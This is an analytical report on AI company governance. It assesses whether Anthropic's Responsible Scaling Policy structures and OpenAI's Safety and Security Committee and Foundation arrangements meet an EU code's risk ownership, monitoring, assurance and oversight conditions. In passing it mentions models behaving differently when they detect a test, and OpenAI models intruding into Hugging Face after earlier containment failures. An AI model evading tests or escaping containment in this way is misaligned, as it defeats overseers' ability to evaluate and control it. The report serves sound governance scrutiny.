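Ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance mostly fall to people inside a company. The main public evidence about these people at Anthropic is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It keeps the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), which dates from the first version in 2023. The RSO is a designated member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy.

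The Code's presumption separates ownership from monitoring, so how the RSO fits it depends on which of the two jobs that person does and what other work they have.

### From draft to approval

The central document under the policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers every model the company has released to the public and some that only its staff use, and it explains whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The report passes through these stages:

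| Stage | Who acts | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and drafting | Anthropic's subject matter experts | Before the decision |
| Criticism of the draft | Other staff, and usually trusted outside experts | Before the decision |
| Approval | The chief executive and the RSO | The decision itself |
| Notification | The board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback | After the decision |
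| Extra approval, if the case relies heavily on "marginal risk" | The board and the Trust | Before Anthropic goes ahead |
| External review, when required or requested | Outside reviewers whom the Trust has approved | At present, usually after the decision |

The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. Because the board and the Trust receive the internal feedback as well as the report, they can see objections that the two executives overrode.

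A marginal risk argument is a claim that the company's models add little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the Trust more than the after-the-fact notice that Conservative Free Press described and strengthens its claim to the oversight role. But the approval power covers only these cases, and the policy does not specify who determines whether the argument played a major role. If the executives decide this, they also control when they need approval.

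Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report for each release. If it releases a model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis only when the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The RSO's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so the RSO presumably approves releases between reports. But the policy does not extend the other stages to the separate analyses, and the board and the Trust might hear of a release only through the Trust's regular briefings, the board's ordinary business or the next Risk Report. The Code, by contrast, requires a Model Report for every model. Anthropic may have a fuller, unpublished procedure for those reports.

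External review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in pace, probably because AI is doing the research. This high threshold matters less because the Trust can also ask for an external review at any time.

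The external reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes that the external review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may make this compulsory.

### What version 3 changed

The first version of the policy set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, made the rules more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

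Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

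The new text still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as good. Version 3.1, released in April, made explicit that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances.

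Critics regarded the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier commitments and that abandoning them would make future trust harder to build, though he credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. In a second post under the same title, he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This slightly overstates the point, since the publication of Risk Reports and the approval stages are firm procedural duties. But he is right that the policy now restricts the company's decisions less than it did. Anthropic can also amend it, with the chief executive and the RSO proposing changes and the board approving them after consulting the Trust.

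A Signatory that drops the pause from its voluntary policy must still find the systemic risks acceptable under Measure 4.2 of the Code before it proceeds. The criteria in Anthropic's EU Framework determine whether the company could count a marginal risk argument towards acceptability under the Code.

While version 3 loosened the rule on pausing, later amendments strengthened outside review. Version 3.2, also in April, gave the Trust regular briefings and the right to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, at least in general terms. It also reduced access inside the company, requiring fully unredacted reports to go to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

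Version 3.4 also revised the definition of automated research that triggers compulsory external review. Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up the work but overall progress stays constant or slows. Such thresholds involve judgement. In February, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

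### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic keeps a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for legal requirements. It published the framework on 19 December 2025, before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

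According to Anthropic's announcement of its Compliance Framework, the document covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. It sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities and explains how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and responds to safety incidents. The announcement does not mention who inside the company is responsible for any of this.

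Neither the announcement of the Compliance Framework nor a later description on Anthropic's Transparency Hub names the EU Code. However, the later description, updated on 23 July 2026, adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks, which now includes all four that the Code requires every Signatory to assess. Anthropic also states that the document serves "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The Compliance Framework may therefore also be the company's Framework under the Code, or Anthropic may have given the AI Office a separate document.

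Anthropic is a Signatory of the Safety and Security chapter, according to *Frontier AI regulations* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, it expected the EU Frameworks to build on its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two documents have since diverged, and the policy now includes a note that Anthropic will use separate documents where legal requirements differ from the policy or go beyond it. The policy therefore shows how Anthropic assigns responsibility in general, but it need not match what the company has told the AI Office.

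In October 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had criticised the Compliance Framework as a weaker alternative to the policy, with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Calvin is right, this gap matters under the Code, because Measure 4.2 applies to the development and use of a model as well as its release.

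### Ownership

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a strong candidate for the Code's risk ownership role. He runs the whole company, including research and product, and must approve every Risk Report. Because he sits on the board, he counts as an executive member of the management body even if "management body" is read strictly.

Kaplan comes closest to a Head of Research, one of the Code's two examples of an owner. He became RSO in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity, taking over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. As RSO, he would be formally responsible for overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources, and for checking major contracts against the policy. The policy gives no task to a head of product, though product decisions affect who can use a model and which safeguards apply.

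The condition also requires operational managers below the owners. The policy assigns "internal subject matter experts" to draft assessments, but it does not make any of them responsible for managing a particular risk, which would include fixing the problems an assessment reveals. Anthropic almost certainly has such managers, since a company of its size could not run its safeguards without them, but it has not published how it divides the work.

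The RSO's formal remit may also exclude cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The RSO is responsible for the policy, whose thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, while these two risks appear in the Compliance Framework. The remit may also exclude the response to serious incidents, which the Code makes part of ownership and Anthropic deals with in the Compliance Framework.

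Whether Anthropic meets the risk ownership condition is **arguable**. Senior executives who run the relevant work approve the main risk decisions, which is the central idea of the condition. The condition could be considered met if the chief executive's general authority covers the remaining risks and the expert teams count as the operational managers. Anthropic could remove the doubt by listing each risk with the executive who answers for it and the manager who handles it day to day.

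### Support and monitoring

Several of the RSO's duties look like monitoring. The RSO receives reports of possible breaches of the policy, interprets it in unclear cases and proposes changes to it. However, the Code bars whoever holds its monitoring role from also running research or product development, which is an obstacle to the RSO filling that role.

Kaplan is probably still the RSO, though the policy does not name the officer and the clearest identification dates from 2024. In April 2026, Mowshowitz listed the chief science officer among those with a veto over major advances in capability, alongside the chief executive, the board and the Trust. The policy gives that role to the RSO, so Mowshowitz evidently took the two to be the same person. A chief science officer at an AI developer would normally be responsible for research. Kaplan cannot meet the condition unless his title is unusually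 narrow and he advises on research without managing it.

There is a serious argument for making a research leader the Responsible Scaling Officer. The evidence about a model's dangers is technical and sometimes misleading. For example, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and Anthropic wants external reviewers who understand such problems. Someone who leads research can tell a convincing evaluation from a weak one, knows what the next training run is likely to produce, and has the authority to stop a run or move researchers to safety work. A compliance officer without that authority might raise careful objections that the research teams ignore.

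The objection is that Kaplan then judges the results of his own work. A research leader succeeds when models become more capable, and delays set back his teams' work. He may sincerely believe an assessment is adequate because he shares the assumptions of the people who wrote it. Kaplan is also one of the founders who together hold the largest block of votes in the company, so he has a personal interest in its success. The chief executive's joint approval does little to correct this, because he too is responsible for research and product.

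The reply is stronger, at least for the purposes of the Code, which asks the monitor to help and check rather than make the final decision. The monitor needs technical knowledge, good staff and access to evidence, but does not have to run research. Kaplan could keep his authority as an owner of the risk while another executive checked the work. The argument for technical authority is about who should own the risk, and the Code already gives ownership to people like Kaplan.

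Anthropic may have someone who could do the monitoring, since in 2024 it was recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the policy day to day. It is unclear from the title whether that person belongs to the executive side or reports to the RSO. Anthropic also planned in 2024 to set up an Executive Risk Council, but the council's stated remit was to oversee security programmes, and security is only part of systemic risk.

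The verdict on support and monitoring is **not shown**. The only executive whom public evidence links to the role appears to hold a conflicting position. However, the Code asks for "at least one" member of the executive side, and Anthropic may have assigned the role to someone else in its EU Framework. If it has not, it could appoint a chief risk officer or make the Head of Responsible Scaling a senior executive. In either case, the person should report to the chief executive or the board's safety and risk committee, not Kaplan.

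### Assurance

Anthropic has several kinds of checks, but they are narrower than assurance under the Code, which covers whether the risk processes as a whole are adequate.

Noncompliance reporting is the most direct channel to the board. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose between the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. When a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic investigates the reports, protects the people who make them from retaliation, and updates the board every quarter, even if it has substantiated no reports. It must notify the board promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something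 might be a breach.

These reporting rules meet part of the concern about the RSO's position, since the RSO cannot keep a complaint secret. They also support the healthy risk culture that Measure 8.3 describes. They provide limited assurance because they depend on an employee noticing and reporting a problem, whereas an auditor would examine the processes even if nobody had complained. The reports also concern breaches of the policy, and a process can comply with it and still be inadequate.

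Anthropic regularly reviews its own implementation of the policy, and about once a year it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures. The policy states that the third party assesses "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy does not name the staff who carry out the internal review, require them to be independent of the RSO, or give either review a reporting line to the board.

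In October 2024 Anthropic published the findings of an internal review, which showed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Publishing its mistakes counts in its favour, but it also judged their importance itself, and its solutions included lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. An independent auditor might have reached the same conclusions, but would have given the board a second opinion.

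External review of Risk Reports comes much closer to the question assurance has to answer. The reviewers consider whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. They may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. The procedure seems capable of producing real disagreement, since Mowshowitz reported in October 2026 that METR had questioned the method of Anthropic's Risk Report while affirming that the risk was low.

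Even so, the reviewers assess a report. They might notice a poor method, but they have no general task of examining how Anthropic finds new risks, follows up on incidents or monitors its safeguards between reports. Anthropic's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does cover a management system. But the standard is a general one for organisations that develop or use AI, and certification does not establish that Anthropic's processes are adequate for systemic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in its table of contents, but a company's own model cannot supply independent assurance, whatever the quality of its review.

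Assurance at Anthropic is **not shown**. The outside checks are substantial, and the Code's phrase "or equivalent" might allow the internal review to stand in for an audit department. But the public documents don't identify a person or body with the duty to draw this evidence together and report to the board, or to another suitable independent body, on whether the whole system works. Anthropic could give that duty to a head of internal audit who reports to the safety and risk committee, and widen the annual third-party review to cover whether the procedures are good enough as well as whether staff followed them.

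## OpenAI: the nonprofit Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee

Two state attorneys general have published the mandate of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so its supervisory duties are fairly clear, unlike those of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board. The SSC can also stop the release of a model. But it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, while a separate for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, does the research and sells the products. The Code's presumption gives the oversight role to a committee of the Signatory's own management body or to a suitable independent body, so the SSC has to qualify as one or the other.

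### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. It launched a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept full control of it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this control. Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

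This plan brought in the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. California's, Rob Bonta, oversees charities that do business or hold assets in the state. They reviewed OpenAI's plans for more than a year and pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge. The restructuring OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 does this, though the nonprofit has less control than before.

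The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives its board the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC (hereafter the company). The board can also remove them. Anthropic's Trust has a similar class of shares but elects only a majority of the directors. Other stockholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the original restructuring plan. The Foundation would choose the replacements.

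The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to alter its mission, sell its material assets or create new shares that vote on directors. The rule on new shares matters because a company can otherwise weaken a controlling shareholder by issuing stock with competing votes.

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could direct the business on any subject. It now acts mostly by choosing the company's directors. The Foundation kept direct power over the company only on safety and security, and it exercises that power through the Safety and Security Committee.

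### What the two attorneys general secured

Bonta and OpenAI set out their terms in a memorandum of understanding published by the California Attorney General (2025). Jennings secured similar commitments before she agreed not to object, as listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Five provisions concern the SSC:

- The committee oversees and reviews the "safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, as they develop and deploy models. The wording comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024.
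- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.
- The committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting the release of a model, even if the model's risks fall below the thresholds in OpenAI's own rules.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever information the directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given about the safety and security of AI.
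- On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the SSC's members must consider only the mission. They may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders.

The first provision is the most important for the Code because it explicitly covers the company's safety processes. Anthropic has published nothing as specific about either of its governance bodies. The power to halt a release goes further than the Code requires.

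The approval right is harder to assess because the memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and only insiders know what that practice was. OpenAI had to give Bonta a copy of the contract, but Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a September update that neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution was public. The group asked, for example, whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. It is also unclear whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal test. Such an order could count as a measure to reduce risk, and the mandate covers development, but the agreements mention halting only in connection with releases.

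The mission-only rule removes a conflict that Anthropic's directors, like those of most public benefit corporations, have to manage. An OpenAI director voting on a safety question cannot justify a risky release by the revenue it would bring. Not For Private Gain called the rule a "critical foundational requirement".

The rule excludes one reason for a decision but leaves directors much room to disagree about the others. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a powerful model early serves humanity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future is safer if many people share the power of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who accepts that argument might release a model that a more cautious director would hold back, and both would be following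 the rule.

A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) saw a related weakness, arguing that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety because neither's mission explicitly mentions it. The short mission statement does omit safety, but the nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation, read out on 80,000 Hours' podcast *OpenAI*, refers to efforts to develop and distribute AGI safely. The company has also adopted the OpenAI Charter, which includes long-term safety among its principles. However, the Charter would be harder to enforce in court because it is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation.

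### How durable the committee's powers are

When he announced the agreement, California Attorney General Bonta said its concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritises safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and either can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The attorneys general can therefore enforce its terms, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without any regulator's consent.

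The SSC's powers are still vulnerable because they depend partly on a contract between the Foundation and the company, and the same people fill most of the seats on both boards. Those people could agree to narrow the committee's authority on behalf of both parties. OpenAI must tell Bonta in advance about any material change to that authority, but the memorandum does not give him an explicit right to block it. He would have to argue that the change violated the agreement or the nonprofit directors' duties to their mission.

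A public share offering would test these arrangements. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration document in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Altman has since said that the company will not go public until it can make confident claims about the safety of its models, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*. He thought investors' expectations could otherwise put pressure on safety decisions. The rules on Class N stock should protect the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm this and that the committee's contractual rights would also survive an offering.

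### Members and record

The SSC's chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In November 2025 the other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command; Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Altman left the committee in 2024. He is the only member of either board who works for OpenAI, so the SSC, which reviews the executives' work, has no executives as members.

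Shortly after the restructuring, O'Brien (2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*) asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential, but he described a broad remit that included cyberattacks, biological weapons, the security of model weights and the effects of chatbots on mental health.

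Kolter gave more detail in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's turn towards profit. According to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had formally requested the delay of a model twice. On many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said he had met no pushback when the committee used its authority.

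Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the SSC has power in practice. He gave it under oath, and Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, accepted it as proof that the committee can use its power to require mitigations. But Kolter did not identify the models, the length of the delays or the problems that caused them. The executives' lack of pushback could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much.

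The testimony also deals with reviews of individual models, which are only part of the Code's oversight role. The SSC's mandate extends to the company's general methods, including how it chooses tests and whether it monitors models that only its staff can use. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the July 2026 intrusion by its own models into the AI platform Hugging Face, but in that case the oversight of a process began after the process had failed.

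In September 2026 OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". A board that followed the mission-only rule might well make such a decision. But OpenAI describes the pause as the company's decision, so it is not evidence of what the SSC does.

### Staff, overlapping boards and conflicts of interest

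Not For Private Gain's September update makes three main criticisms of the Foundation's oversight. The first is that the SSC consists of part-time board members, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had not yet appointed a chief executive. OpenAI has said that the Foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion over a year, and the areas it lists are life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

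Tyler Whitmer, one of the group's lawyers, had raised this problem in November 2025, telling 80,000 Hours that leaving the work to "four volunteer corporate directors" would be a big failure mode. He worried they would face enormous pressure to allow the release of valuable products. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who also criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter at the time, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

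Like most board committees, the SSC relies on the company's employees. Its requests for more data show that it does not simply accept what it receives, but it can only ask about problems it knows of. The staff who prepare its papers work for the executives whose decisions it reviews. If it had a few staff of its own, they could look for unreported problems. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew, before the Hugging Face intrusion, of OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its models.

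The group also objects that the two boards are almost the same. In September Kolter was the only Foundation director it could identify who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, so most of its own directors would be judging themselves. As Foundation directors they owe their duties to the mission and the public, but as company directors they must also consider stockholders, except on safety and security. The memorandum requires them to attend annual training on both sets of duties, provided by the company's chief compliance officer with outside lawyers.

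Directors who sit on both boards have the advantage of learning about the company's plans as they take shape. The SSC's chair gets some of this benefit from his right to observe meetings, without taking on the company directors' other duties. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, so they depend on what the company and its directors tell them.

Some directors have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the agreement's first year, reports that D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. The mission-only rule forbids directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but it cannot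 remove a bias they are unaware of. The Foundation also gains from the company's growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and it will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain thought this could lead the committee to favour speed.

Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial added to the group's doubts. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. Because the question was about research, his answer does not show that he thinks the Foundation has no oversight role, but it was a strange way to describe a body whose committee can stop the company's releases.

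### Paul Christiano and the second independent seat

The agreements require a second director, in addition to the SSC chair, to sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had one year from the restructuring to comply. No such director was in place when Not For Private Gain wrote its update.

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, and will stay out of its work on OpenAI and its model evaluations.

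Whether Christiano satisfies the requirement may depend on which agreement applies. Delaware's version requires at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the SSC, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano clearly meet that. California's version requires that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally in October 2025, this could mean that someone who was already a director had to leave the company's board, and Christiano was not yet a director then.

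The clause is more naturally read as requiring such a director to be in place when the year ends. Its purpose is to give the nonprofit a second independent voice, which doesn't depend on the person being a new recruit. Christiano's observer seat doesn't prevent this either, because an observer has no vote and the memorandum gives Kolter similar rights while requiring him to stay off the company's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which describes the appointment as the bare minimum, accepts that it meets the requirement.

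Christiano's appointment changes the committee more than the board. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit outside the company's board, compared with two of the SSC's five members, if the other three members from November 2025 are still serving. Christiano also brings detailed knowledge of how models fail and how evaluators test them, which the Foundation presented as a way to challenge prevailing assumptions. His appointment does not solve the staffing problem, because he is another part-time member with a second job.

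### The mission report and the California lawsuit

The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first one around the end of October 2026 and asked OpenAI to use it to explain how the SSC had exercised its authority, what staff and money it had, and how it learned of safety incidents. Searches up to 4 December found no report. The memorandum does not fix a calendar date, so the report is not necessarily late, and OpenAI may have published it somewhere obscure. Until it appears, Kolter's testimony remains the most detailed public account of the committee's work.

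Bonta's relationship with OpenAI has become more hostile. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, had urged him to revisit his agreement, according to the Economic Security Project. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". According to the Los Angeles Times, he sued under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and did not accuse the SSC of neglecting its duties.

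OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the news agency AFP that the company had acted thoroughly and openly to understand and correct its models' behaviour. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories face, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. Both points may be right, but neither establishes who was supervising the tests. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

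### Board committee or independent body

Three bodies at OpenAI could claim the Code's oversight role:

| Body | Corporation it belongs to | Executives among its members | Known responsibility for systemic risk | Basis of its claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation | None | Safety and security processes across the group | Suitable independent body |
| Audit & Risk Committee | The company | None allowed | Not public | Committee of the management body |
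| Full board of the company | The company | Altman | Safety decisions, on the mission alone | Suitable independent body, but weak because the Code's other option is a specific committee |

A management body is an organ of the Signatory itself, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, which is a separate corporation from the company. The SSC could therefore belong to the Signatory's management body only if the Foundation were the Signatory, which is unlikely because the Foundation does not develop models or put them on the market. One could argue that the SSC is part of the company's management body in substance, because the Foundation appoints the company's directors and the company's certificate of incorporation refers to the committee by name. But the SSC's direct power over the company comes largely from a contract.

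The memorandum requires the company to have an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors, which gives the committee the right legal position for an oversight role under the Code. However, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists, and the agreements don't make it responsible for the risks of AI models. Since OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already covers those risks, the Audit & Risk Committee may deal mainly with accounts and legal risk.

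The SSC therefore has to qualify as a suitable independent body. Most of its members probably sit on the board of the company they supervise, but the wording of Measure 8.1 implies that the supervisory side of a company's own board is independent enough. A committee made up entirely of the company's outside directors would meet the condition. The SSC's members are either outside directors or, like its chair, further removed from the company, so it would be odd if the SSC did not qualify.

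Critics of the overlapping boards want the nonprofit to be independent of the company's commercial interests, the independence that the attorneys general were trying to protect. The Code's condition is instead independence from the executives who create and manage the risk. Directors who attend both boards can still be independent of Altman and his staff, although their business ties to OpenAI are a fair reason for doubt.

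The committee is also suitable. Its members have expertise in AI and cybersecurity, its written mandate covers the company's processes, and it has delayed models before. The mandate extends to every company the nonprofit controls, so it would apply whichever of them had signed the Code.

The verdict on oversight is **fits**, based on the committee's published mandate, which is backed by a contract that binds the company, and not on the committee's veto. The AI Office could still find that the committee does not supervise the company's processes in practice, for example if there were evidence that executives had kept serious failures from it. The Office could also issue guidance that requires more distance between an independent body and the Signatory's board. OpenAI could guard against this by giving the company's own Audit & Risk Committee a formal role in systemic risk alongside the SSC.

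### Whether the committee has enough resources

If the company signed the Code, Measure 8.2 makes the company's board responsible for overseeing the Safety and Security Committee's resources, even though the committee reports to the Foundation's board.

OpenAI has a stronger rule on resources than most companies. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the Foundation, without charge, with the staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and tools. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The clause does not mention the SSC, so *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far when it claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. However, the Foundation's board could demand staff for the SSC, and the company could not refuse. If the committee has no staff, the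 board has either chosen not to ask for them or not thought them necessary.

Little is known about the resources the SSC has received. The best evidence is for its access to information, because its chair can attend the company's meetings and its requests for data have delayed releases. Apart from its own members, it has no visible staff. OpenAI has not published a budget for the committee or said whether it can use the company's computing power to run or commission its own tests. If it cannot, a committee that doubts an internal result must ask the team that produced the result to check it.

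Outside experts could fill part of the gap. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin independent assessments of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. If these assessors report to the SSC as well as to management, the committee will have a source of information independent of the executives it oversees.

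The verdict on the committee's resources is **not shown**. The Code requires resources appropriate to the risks, not a separate staff, and a committee with quick access to people inside the company might need few employees. However, OpenAI has decided that at least one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, has critical cyber capabilities, and greater risks call for more support. OpenAI could answer most of the question by stating in its mission report how many people work for the SSC, what they cost and who can dismiss them.

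## OpenAI: executives, the Safety Advisory Group and internal assurance

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) supervises decisions by OpenAI's executives, and two company documents describe how the executives make them. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, is OpenAI's voluntary policy on the most dangerous capabilities of its models. OpenAI wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators in California and the EU. It published this document in May 2026 and presents it as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. Anthropic has not linked any of its published documents to the Code so explicitly.

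### OpenAI Ireland Limited and its board

Section 6 of the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers responsibility for managing risk in less than a page, divides legal responsibility between two companies in the OpenAI group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the EU provider of OpenAI's models with systemic risk, is responsible for compliance with the Code. Its board of directors is to "exercise systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes".

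The rest of the section is general. Both companies maintain governance structures designed to meet the law, and OpenAI uses legal and compliance reviews to check that its risk functions follow the document. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. The section names no executive or director and mentions only oversight among the Code's four responsibilities.

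The choice of the Irish board makes OpenAI's oversight harder to assess. That board is part of the provider's own management body, but it is a full board rather than a specific committee, and its independence is unknown. Corporate groups often appoint their own employees to the boards of their subsidiaries, and such directors would be supervising their superiors. The Irish directors have some power in principle, because a provider can decline to place a model on the EU market.

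The verdict of *fits* still holds because it is based on the SSC, whose mandate covers every company the Foundation controls. It would drop to *arguable* if the AI Office treated the Irish board as the only overseer that counts in the EU. Measure 8.2 is also difficult to apply if the Irish company is the Signatory, because its board then has to oversee the resources of risk staff who mostly work for other companies in the group.

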